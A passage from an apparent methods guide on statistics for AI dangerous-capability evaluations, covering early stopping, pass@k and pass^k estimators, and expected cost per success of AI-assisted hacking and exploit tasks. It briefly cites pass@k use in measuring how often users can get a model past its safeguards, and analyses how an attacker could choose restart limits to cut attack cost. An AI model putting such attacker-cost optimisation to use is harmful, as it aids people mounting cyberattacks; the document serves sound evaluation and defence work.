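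Pilditch tested optstop on public benchmarks in nine settings, with three kinds of score and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, with ten attempts per question. The evaluators ran every planned trial, then compared the full results with those at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For pass-or-fail scores, which are the most common in agent evaluations, the saving would have been 59% to 84%.

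A narrow interval near zero can be misleading, because an agent that rarely succeeds may not have succeeded yet. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that a single rare success "can be the whole point of the test". When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval itself must be narrower than 1 point.

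None of the nine settings tested this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. In a separate simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But for this simulation Pilditch had set the safeguard to start below 10% instead of the default 1%. If the safeguard depends on the estimate that optstop reports, an estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered it at the default, and sampling would still have stopped after 120 trials.

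Even when the safeguard works, precision is the wrong goal in a search for a rare dangerous success. If p0 is 0.1%, an interval 1 percentage point wide is ten times too wide to show that the agent's success rate is below p0. The statistical model for groups of questions also limits each question's success rate to at least about 0.25%, so it cannot represent an agent whose rate is below p0. Asking for a narrower interval would not control how often a dangerous agent passes the test.

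Pilditch defends stopping at any time because, in a Bayesian analysis, the final probabilities depend only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. This is correct for someone who accepts the prior and the model, but it does not guarantee that the intervals will contain the true rate of success at the labeled rate. In another of Pilditch's simulations, intervals labeled 94% contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. That may be acceptable for an average benchmark score, but it is too unreliable for a claim that an agent is safe to release.

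### Matching the procedure to the claim

| Claim | Procedure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below p0, and the evaluator expects no successes | Fixed plan with no successes allowed | At the first success or after the last planned run |
| The rate is below p0, but an occasional success is plausible | A few planned looks, or Wald's test with a maximum number of runs | At a boundary or the maximum |
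| The rate is below a threshold that may change, or testing will continue after release | Confidence sequence | At any time |
| The agent can succeed at least once | Repeated runs | At the first verified success |
| The agent succeeds at about a stated rate | Fixed number of runs, or a confidence sequence | After the last planned run, or when the sequence is narrow enough |
| The agent has a stated average score on a large benchmark | optstop or group sequential testing | When the interval reaches the chosen width |

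All of these procedures except the search for a single success assume that the success probability stays the same throughout the test. Early stopping makes a temporary fault harder to notice. If a server is misconfigured on the first day and the agent fails all 31 runs, Wald's test ends that day with a negative result. The evaluator should spread even a short test over several days and run the reference solution again before accepting an early negative result.

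## Reporting success within k attempts

For each task, the evaluator counts c successes in n runs and usually turns that count into a single figure. A common choice is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The measure comes from research on programs written by language models, where another attempt is easy to generate and a computer can check each answer.

### From code generation to dangerous tasks

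Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translates informal descriptions of programs into C++. It solved 44.7% of problems when it could compile and test up to 100 candidate programs per problem before submitting one, compared with about 25% when it submitted its first translation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, defined pass@k as it is now used. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

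Those extra attempts help only if someone can tell which program works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. Codex-S, an improved version of Codex, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and produced at least one working program in 100 attempts for 77.5%. When the researchers chose one of the 100 without the tests, taking the program whose tokens were most probable on average under the model, they solved only 44.5%.

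*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers now also use the measure in safety evaluations, including tests of whether users can get a model to ignore its safeguards. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, k is the number of attempts an attacker can make, and the oracle is the attacker's ability to recognize a success. If that ability is limited, k should be smaller. For example, if an agent writes a working recipe on 5% of runs, an attacker who makes 100 runs will almost certainly get at least one. But if the attacker can test only five of the 100, picked at random, the chance of finding a working recipe is 23%, which is pass@5.

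The best settings also depend on k. At higher temperatures a model's attempts vary more, which helps when only one has to succeed. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. An evaluator who tunes an agent for single attempts may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve by tuning it for repeated attempts.

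### Estimating pass@k from n runs

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten runs and see whether any succeeds, but this gives only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead make n runs, where n is at least k, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only failures, so the estimate is the share that contain at least one success. Each set consists of k independent runs, so its chance of containing a success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected value of the estimate is therefore also 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which makes the estimator unbiased, or correct on average over many repetitions of the test.

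Suppose an agent succeeds once in 20 runs and an attacker can make ten attempts. A random set of ten runs includes the successful one half the time:

1 − C(19, 10) / C(20, 10) = 1 − 92,378 / 184,756 = 0.50

A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate, c/n, in place of p:

1 − (1 − 1/20)¹⁰ = 0.40

The shortcut is equivalent to drawing ten runs from the 20 and putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs come up more than once, so the ten draws contain only about eight different runs on average. The shortcut therefore underestimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within ten separate attempts.

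To see the bias, suppose the true success rate p is 5%. The true pass@10 is then 40%. The shortcut gives this value when one run in 20 succeeds, but the number of successes varies from test to test.

| Successes in 20 runs | Chance if p = 5% | Unbiased estimate of pass@10 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 76% | 65% |
| 3 | 6% | 89% | 80% |
| Average over all possible tests | | 40% | 34% |

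The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average because pass@k rises more and more slowly as p increases. A lucky count therefore raises the estimate by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

With 200 runs the shortcut would average 39%, so the same agent would seem more capable just because the evaluator tested it more. Comparisons are therefore unfair when n differs. *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark for code-writing models, notes that the developers of the StarCoder model used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models accessed through a provider.

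### How precise the estimate is

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance of the estimator for a single task. For pass@k it is

variance = Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻ʳ − (1 − p)²ᵏ]

where the sum runs from r = 1 to k, and w(r) is the chance that two randomly chosen sets of k runs have exactly r runs in common:

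w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

When k is close to n, the sets share most of their runs, so averaging over them removes little of the random variation. When k equals n, there is only one set, so the estimate can only be 0% or 100%. The table shows the effect for an agent with p = 5%, whose true pass@10 is 40%.

| Runs (n) | Standard deviation of the pass@10 estimate | Chance of an estimate of 0% |
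|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 points | 60% |
| 20 | 32 points | 36% |
| 50 | 20 points | 8% |
| 100 | 14 points | 0.6% |
| 200 | 10 points | Less than 0.01% |

Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate the probability of success within k attempts, for k up to 100. Their estimates for single problems could be quite noisy, but they averaged over 164 problems. An evaluator with one dangerous task cannot reduce the noise this way.

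The usual standard error substitutes c/n for the unknown p. Like the normal approximation, this wrongly gives zero uncertainty when every run fails or every run succeeds. For a single task, it is simpler to calculate an exact interval for p and convert its two ends with 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, one success in 20 runs gives an interval for p from 0.13% to 25%. The interval for pass@10 is then about 1% to 94%, which summarizes the evidence better than 0.50 does.

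### Success on every attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, for customer-service agents that have to handle the same kind of request correctly again and again. For a single task it equals pᵏ, and the unbiased estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k also has a shortcut, (c/n)ᵏ, which appears in explainers such as Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, but this one is biased upwards. For 10 successes in 20 runs, it gives a pass^5 of 3.1%, while the unbiased estimate is 1.6%.

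In the tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o almost always succeeded on some tasks and often failed on others, which the single-attempt average does not show.

Newer agents still have a wide gap between the two measures. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out multi-step tasks in software products, Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%, and GPT-5.5 had 83.0% and 57.6%. Princeton's reliability tracker shows a substantial gap for every model it covers.

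Pass@k fits the criminal who can keep retrying, and pass^k fits an attack that needs several successes in a row. The spy has only one chance, so k is 1 and both measures equal p. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. When the task is dangerous, pass@k is the pessimistic figure from a safety standpoint. Neither is a true bound, because a larger k would raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

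### How pass@k misleads

Choosing k out of habit can change which agent looks more dangerous. Suppose agent A succeeds on 20% of runs at each of two tasks, while agent B succeeds on 90% of runs at one task and never at the other. Averaged over the two tasks, B has the higher success rate with one attempt per task (45% to 20%), but A has the higher rate of success within ten attempts (89% to 50%). Which comparison matters depends entirely on the threat model.

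Milletarì and Kundu found a case in which the choice of k hid a change. They compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training on 507 business tasks in five settings. Training raised the average single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the setting. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. If the tasks had been attacks, an evaluator who reported only pass@20 would have missed the gain for attackers who get one attempt.

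Readers can't judge how strong the evidence for a pass@k score is without n, the number of runs. One success in 20 runs and 13 successes in 200 both give a pass@10 of about 50%, but the interval is 1% to 94% for the first and 30% to 68% for the second. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely state how many runs their scores are based on, even for pass@1.

Making only k runs has a similar effect, because a single success then raises the estimated pass@k to 100%. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", which gives an estimated pass@10 of 100%, although the true value could be as low as about 50%.

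People sometimes leave out k when they repeat a result. "Codex solves 70% of the problems" is true with 100 attempts per problem and an oracle to choose among them, but most people would take it to describe a single attempt, for which the figure is 29%. A related mistake is to run a whole benchmark five times and quote the best total. That total is too high for pass@1, and it isn't pass@5 either, because pass@5 takes the best result on each task separately.

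If no run succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, which looks like proof of safety. The 95% upper bound on pass@k after n failures is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

For an attacker with ten attempts, the bound is 78% after 20 failures and 26% after 100. The evaluator should report this bound instead of the zero.

An average over a suite can hide how an agent performs on the one task that matters. Suppose two agents attempt 50 hacking tasks. The first succeeds half the time on one task and never on the others, while the second has a 0.2% chance of success on every task. Both have an average pass@10 of 2.0%, but an attacker who can retry will reliably succeed at one particular attack with the first agent. In the Qwen comparison, the average for banking tasks rose by 14.5 points after training, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Chance probably explains some of those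 falls.

The evaluator also has to estimate pass@k for each task before averaging the results. The first of those two agents has an average success rate of 1%, and putting that average into the formula would give a pass@10 of 9.6%, almost five times the correct value.

### Ten runs or ten submissions

Some tests let an agent submit several answers within one run, for example by trying passwords or secret codes until one is accepted. Ten submissions in one run are not equivalent to ten separate runs, because they share the same history. One early mistake can spoil all of them, and the agent can learn from each rejection.

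Suppose an agent misreads the network at the start of half its runs, after which no submission can succeed. In the other half, each submission has an independent 20% chance of success. One run with ten submissions succeeds 45% of the time, while at least one of ten runs with one submission each succeeds 65% of the time, because each new run gives the agent another chance to read the network correctly.

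Feedback has the opposite effect. In the study by Kulal and colleagues, the 100 trials were steps in one search. When a program failed to compile, the better version of the system used the error messages to decide which line to change next. Its success rate after 100 trials is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate for 100 independent attempts. The system could also check its candidates only against public tests, while the researchers judged its final program on hidden tests as well. A program that passed the public tests could still be wrong, much as an attacker may wrongly believe an attack has worked.

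The estimator for pass@k applies only to independent runs. An evaluator should count a run with ten permitted submissions as one run and report the submission limit as part of the configuration. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) notes more generally that changing a resource limit or the scoring rule changes the quantity measured. If attackers could both submit repeatedly and start again, the evaluator can measure the success rate of runs that allow repeated submissions and use it to calculate pass@k.

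### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models, because the rankings are unstable when there are few trials. Their replacement starts from a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. After c successes in n trials, the estimated success rate for a question is

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

and a model's score is the average over all questions, with an interval around it. They advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The method also works for graded results, such as partly correct answers. For pass-or-fail results it ranks models in exactly the same order as their average accuracy, so what it adds is mainly the interval.

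Hariri and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with pass@k by giving 11 models the questions from four mathematics competitions, with 80 trials per question. They then resampled the results and counted how many trials it took for the ranking to match the one from all 80 trials and stay that way. On HMMT'25, the Bayesian method needed 44 trials on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On BrUMO'25, they needed 27 and about 49. On AIME'25, even the Bayesian ranking did not settle reliably within 80 trials. Models with similar accuracy take many trials to rank correctly by any method. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 trials on each of 30 questions put them in the right order only 84% of the time.

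This is good evidence that average accuracy is a faster way to find the model with the highest average accuracy, since the 80-trial ranking used as the standard was itself based on average accuracy. It does not show that pass@k is a poor measure of what an attacker can do in k attempts. The two measures rank agents A and B differently because average accuracy measures success per attempt, while pass@k measures success within k attempts. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu have since supplied one.

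The Bayesian approach can estimate pass@k itself by averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the updated distribution of p. With the same prior, one success in 20 runs gives a pass@10 of 55%. Ten failures in ten runs give 48%, which is far more sensible than zero, but the Jeffreys prior would lower that 48% to 29%. When successes are rare, evaluators who report such an estimate should also show how much it changes with the prior.

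### The case for keeping pass@k

When someone can retry and recognize a success, pass@k determines the risk, and no average across tasks can replace it. It can also reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses. Milletarì and Kundu describe the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently. Further training may make those solutions more common, so a wide gap on a dangerous task deserves attention even if the single-attempt rate is low. But Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well an agent will do after more training.

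Developers can also train models to succeed within k attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that ordinary training rewards each attempt separately and so neglects variety among attempts, which limits progress on harder problems. Its method rewards the set of attempts as a whole. An evaluator who looked only at the average success rate could underestimate a model trained this way.

If the evaluator publishes the number of successes c and the number of runs n for each task, readers can calculate pass@k for any k up to n, so the evaluator does not have to guess which k they will need. Someone worried about a spy wants pass@1, while someone worried about a criminal gang may want pass@50, which requires an n of at least 50. From three successes in ten runs, a reader can calculate a pass@1 of 30%, a pass@3 of 71%, a pass@5 of 92% and a pass^2 of 7%, along with an interval for each.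 Singh and Singh prove that when k is larger than n, the counts generally do not determine a suite's pass@k without further assumptions, even if the suite has an unlimited number of tasks.

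## Measuring what a success costs

Pass@k counts an attacker's attempts but ignores what they cost. If an agent succeeds on 1% of runs, an attacker with $1,000 has a 99% chance of at least one success when a run costs $2, but only a 10% chance when a run costs $100. Researchers who benchmark stochastic optimizers have a similar problem. They have to compare slow searches that usually succeed with fast ones that usually fail, so they directly measure the running time needed for a success.

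### Fixing the target and recording the cost

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a benchmarking platform of the same name that compares numerical optimizers, programs that search for the input at which a function has its lowest value. A tester can fix the number of candidate solutions each optimizer may try and record how good a solution it finds, or fix a target and record how many candidates it tries before reaching it. Hansen and colleagues prefer a fixed target because the numbers of tries can be compared as ratios. For example, an optimizer that needs 1,000 tries is ten times as fast as one that needs 10,000. Ratios of error are less useful because nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to halve the error.

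Agent evaluations usually fix a budget and report the share of runs that succeed within it. Each task already has a success criterion, so an evaluator can switch to the fixed-target approach just by recording how many tokens or dollars each run had used when it succeeded.

Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, a paper first presented in 1998, turn such records into a curve called a run-time distribution. The tester makes n runs with a high limit and calculates, for every cost t,

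F(t) = number of runs that succeeded at a cost of t or less / n

F(t) is the share of all runs that have succeeded by time t. Failed runs stay in the denominator, so the curve levels off below 100% if some runs never succeed. A user with a deadline needs the value of F(t) at that deadline, though the average cost may be enough for someone with unlimited time.

The rest of the curve is hard to estimate from the average alone. Hoos and Stützle consider a program whose run time has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and ask how long a user must wait for a 99% chance of a solution. Someone who knows only the mean must allow 10,000 seconds to guarantee that chance. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds. If the user also knows that the run time follows an exponential distribution, in which an unfinished run always has the same chance of succeeding in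 the next second, 460 seconds are enough.

### The expected cost with restarts

Suppose an attacker starts one run after another until one succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so

expected cost = E[cost of a success] + ((1 − p)/p) × E[cost of a failure]

where E[ ] means the average. If p is 20%, a successful run costs $3 and a failed one $10, the attacker pays for four failures on average, and the expected cost is $3 + 4 × $10 = $43.

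To estimate this from c successes in n runs, the evaluator replaces p with c/n, which turns (1 − p)/p into (n − c)/c. The average cost of a failure is the total cost of the failures divided by n − c, so n − c cancels:

total cost of successes / c + ((n − c)/c) × total cost of failures / (n − c) = total cost of all runs / c

COCO reports this figure as the average runtime. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It divides the average cost of an attempt by the probability of success, so the cost is infinite if success is impossible.

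In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, applies expected cost per success to dangerous-capability evaluations. The company defines this measure as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, and gives two results for a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
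|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford an attack that costs $224 per success, even if only 1.7% of attempts succeed. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this manageable. Cost per success also reveals changes that a success rate would miss. If a new model succeeds as often as the old one at a hundredth of the price, many more people can afford the attack.

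Failures account for about 99% of the expected cost in both cases, so the price of a successful run barely affects it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs searching for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, a figure that, according to the paper, "only makes sense with full hindsight".

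The cost of a success also depends on what counts as one. If only that flaw counts, the cost was up to $20,000. But the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If every finding counts and there were about 40, the average cost was at most about $500 per finding.

An expected cost is an average over many attackers, and a single attacker may pay much more or less. In the $224 case, an attacker with a budget of $224 has a 63% chance of success. Half of attackers would succeed for about $156 or less, while one in 20 would still not have succeeded after spending about $670.

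### How uncertain the cost is

Irregular gives neither the number of runs behind each figure nor a confidence interval. A rate of 1.7% could come from one success in 60 runs. In that case the exact 95% interval for p would be 0.042% to 8.9%, and dividing $3.81 by each end gives an expected cost between $43 and about $9,000. That range includes both amounts a teenager could afford and amounts that would deter many criminals.

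When successes are rare, the precision of the cost estimate depends almost entirely on how many successes the evaluator has seen. The table gives the 95% interval as a multiple of the estimated cost.

| Successes observed | Lowest plausible cost | Highest plausible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 times the estimate | 40 times |
| 2 | 0.28 times | 8.3 times |
| 3 | 0.34 times | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 0.54 times | 2.1 times |
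| 30 | 0.70 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 0.82 times | 1.2 times |

About ten successes are therefore needed to know the cost to within a factor of two. At $224 each, that would take around $2,240.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues based a conclusion about profit on two successes. They ran a GPT-5 agent once on each of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The agent found two exploitable flaws, and the runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1,738 per flaw. In simulation, the exploits earned an average of $1,847 each, for an average profit of $109.

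That search earned slightly more than it cost, which shows that a profitable search is possible. It is weak evidence that the next one would be profitable, because two successes are consistent with a cost per flaw of anywhere from about $480 to $14,000. Even if such searches find two flaws on average, about 41% of them would find one or none, and those would lose money if each exploit earned $1,847.

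Stopping at the first success inflates the estimated success rate, but it does not bias the estimated cost per success. If many evaluators each stop at their first success, the average amount they spend will be close to the true expected cost. Any single evaluator's figure is still very uncertain, as the first row of the table shows.

### Runs that the budget cuts off

When a run reaches its limit of 50 million tokens without succeeding, the evaluator learns only that success would have taken more than 50 million tokens, if it was possible at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these runs out would reduce the calculated cost of a success on Irregular's network challenge from $965 to $7.15. The evaluator should include the full cost of these runs in the total and limit the conclusion to runs of up to 50 million tokens.

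Censored runs need more care when they stop at different points. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 8 million and another after 20 million, while a server failure ends two others at 10 million. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, updates the estimate at each success. After the success at 8 million, 90% of runs are still unsuccessful. At 20 million, one of the seven runs still going succeeds, so the estimated share still unsuccessful falls to 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%. The estimated success rate by 50 million tokens is therefore 23%. Counting the interrupted runs as failures would give 20%, and dropping them would give 25%.

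This method assumes that the interruption had nothing to do with how well the run was going. If an agent gives up by itself, the run counts as a failure, because a larger budget would not have changed the agent's decision. Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016), in a companion *COCO* paper on running the experiments, treat an optimizer's stopping rule as part of the optimizer. But when the tester imposes the limit and fewer than half the runs succeed within it, they warn that the calculated cost is probably too high. For a dangerous agent, this error overstates the cost of an attack.

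If no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, but the upper confidence bound on p still gives a lower bound on the cost:

lowest plausible cost = ((1 − upper bound on p) / upper bound on p) × average cost of a failed run

If ten or more runs all fail, the 95% lower confidence bound on the expected cost of a success is roughly a third of the evaluator's total spending. After 285 failed runs at $100 each, for example, the bound is about $9,500.

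Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent on each unsolved task, because a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If each sum paid for many runs, the lower bounds on the expected cost of a success are about $3,300 and $0.67. Irregular also treats zero successes as a sign that the task likely marks the limit of the model's capability, which is often a stronger conclusion than the runs support. After sixty failed runs at $3.81 each, the expected cost of a success could still be as low as $74, a third of the cost of the encryption challenge that the model did solve.

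The bound is even weaker with few runs. If Claude Opus 4.5's five failed runs on "The Last Ones" each used the whole budget of 100 million tokens, the lowest plausible figure is 122 million tokens per success, little more than the budget for one run.

As with fuzzers, the bound applies only to the run length tested. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand runs of 20 million tokens would therefore all have failed, and the evaluator would have calculated that each success takes at least 6.7 billion tokens. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, using at most about 333 million tokens per success.

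### When to give up and start again

An attacker can choose when to abandon a run. If F(t) is the chance of success by cost t, the expected cost of stopping every unsuccessful run at t and starting again is

expected cost = average cost of a run stopped at t / F(t)

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, each run has a budget of 100 million tokens. Two succeed after 4 million tokens, 12 after 10 million, six after 30 million and four after 80 million. The other 76 never succeed.

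| Limit per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 2% | 200 million |
| 10 million | 14% | 71 million |
| 30 million | 20% | 135 million |
| 80 million | 24% | 280 million |
| 100 million | 24% | 343 million |

Most runs stop before they can succeed if the limit is very short, but if it is long, the attacker pays for many stuck runs. An evaluator who reported only the figure for 100 million tokens would overstate the attacker's cost almost fivefold.

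Whether restarting helps depends on how the chance of success changes during a run. If success is equally likely at every step, restarting does not change the expected cost. Restarts save money when an agent tends to settle on a mistaken idea, and waste it when the agent builds steadily toward a solution. Hoos and Stützle compared two search programs on one logic problem. The first had the higher success rate for about 120 steps, but it leveled off at about 9% and the second overtook it. Restarting the first program every 57 steps made it about 24% faster overall than the second.

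Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out the theory of restarts in 1993. If the run-time distribution is known, restarting at one well-chosen time limit minimizes the expected total run time. If it is unknown, the searcher can use limits that follow the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in some fixed unit of time. The expected total run time then exceeds the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time. An attacker who knows nothing about the agent's run times can therefore still benefit from restarts.

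For this reason, a success on Irregular's network challenge might have been possible for less than $965. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, and failed runs cost about $42, judging by the figures. If every successful run had cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would have paid about $240 per success. This is speculative, because there may have been few successes and some may have cost more than $10. An evaluator with enough successes can use half of the runs to choose the spending limit with the lowest cost per success, and the other half to estimate that cost. Using the same runs for both would make the cost look too low.

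### What larger token budgets reveal

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular tested recent models on their own hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget were still fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60.

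On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again, as restart theory predicts. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each doubling also doubles the tokens a failed run uses, so a larger budget eventually raises the cost per success for someone who can start again. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole budget, a success takes about 40 million tokens with the smaller limit and at least 117 million with the larger one. A criminal who can retry would therefore choose short runs, but a spy who gets only one attempt would choose a long run because it is more likely to succeed.

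AISI calculated these cost curves over groups of tasks, so the limit that minimizes cost for a group may be wrong for every task in it. Hoos and Stützle showed this on 100 logic problems. Their averaged curve suggested stopping at about 750 steps, but on individual problems success was about equally likely at every step, so no limit was better than another. The averaged curve favored 750 steps because stopping there solved the easy problems quickly and gave up on the hard ones. If the hardest task is the dangerous one, an evaluator who adopts the group's limit may stop every run before the agent solves it. AISI also cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

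Later work at AISI gives a rough guide to how large a token budget should be. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week of work took billions, though the variation around this trend was large. An evaluator who allows 5 million tokens for a task that takes an expert 20 hours should still expect even a capable agent to fail.

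More tokens help less on some other kinds of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) raised the token budgets of six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. On FrontierMath, which contains advanced mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million raised them by 11.9 points. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose by 1.3 points or less, though two of these benchmarks already allowed up to 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

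### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the success rate of one long run with the pass@10 of ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs sharing the total | Total at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
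| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

A model answers the questions in the first two benchmarks without tools, so even a short run can produce a complete answer. The other three require many steps with tools, and on these, ten short runs did worse than one long run until the total reached at least several million tokens. The large gains on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam also require someone who can recognize the best of ten answers.

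Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single run of 10 million tokens than with ten runs of 1 million, although the test had only 12 problems. If this continues, evaluations that use many short runs will underestimate new models more than old ones. The comparison included no hacking tasks, so an evaluator concerned about attacks should measure the run-time distribution on the attack task being evaluated. The evaluator can start with a few large-budget runs to see whether successes come late, then choose the length of the remaining runs.

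### Where a cost estimate can mislead

Prices change quickly. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and recommends reporting tokens alongside dollars. If a negative claim rests on a success costing at least $9,500, a tenfold fall in prices would lower that bound to $950, even if the agent had not changed. Evaluators should date the prices they use and recalculate the bound when prices change.

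Newer models may also need fewer tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models, and concluded that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. This holds only if failed runs became cheaper at the same rate. In their search of 2,849 contracts, they spent nearly all the money on runs that found nothing, so the saving could be much smaller.

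Attackers' costs also differ from evaluators' costs. A skilled group may build a better scaffold and pay less per success, while a beginner who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup would pay more. Attackers can also choose easier targets. Xiao and colleagues call their own cost a rough upper bound because someone could use simple checks to skip contracts unlikely to have a flaw. But a token bill leaves out servers, stolen credentials, and the work of checking whether an attack succeeded. Irregular recommends a safety margin for such differences. If an evaluator thinks attackers could be five times as efficient, the evaluator's lower bound on the cost of a success must be at least $50,000 to support a claim that attackers with $10,000 can't afford one.

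*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so its reliability is often critical. If other targets are available, the formula still works as long as the cost of a failure includes everything the attacker loses. Suppose each failed intrusion costs a group $100,000 in lost access and preparation. At a success rate of 1.7%, the expected cost per success is about $5.8 million, and the price of tokens hardly matters. With only one target and one attempt, the formula does not apply, and cost matters only because the run must fit the attacker's budget.

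Finally, an average cost per success over different tasks may describe none of them. Suppose every run costs $1 and an agent succeeds on 10% of runs at one task and 0.1% at another, so a success costs $10 on the first and $1,000 on the second. Pooling 1,000 runs of each gives about 101 successes for $2,000, or roughly $20 per success, which is far too low for the harder task. Averaging the two costs instead gives $505, about 50 times the cost of a success on the easier task.

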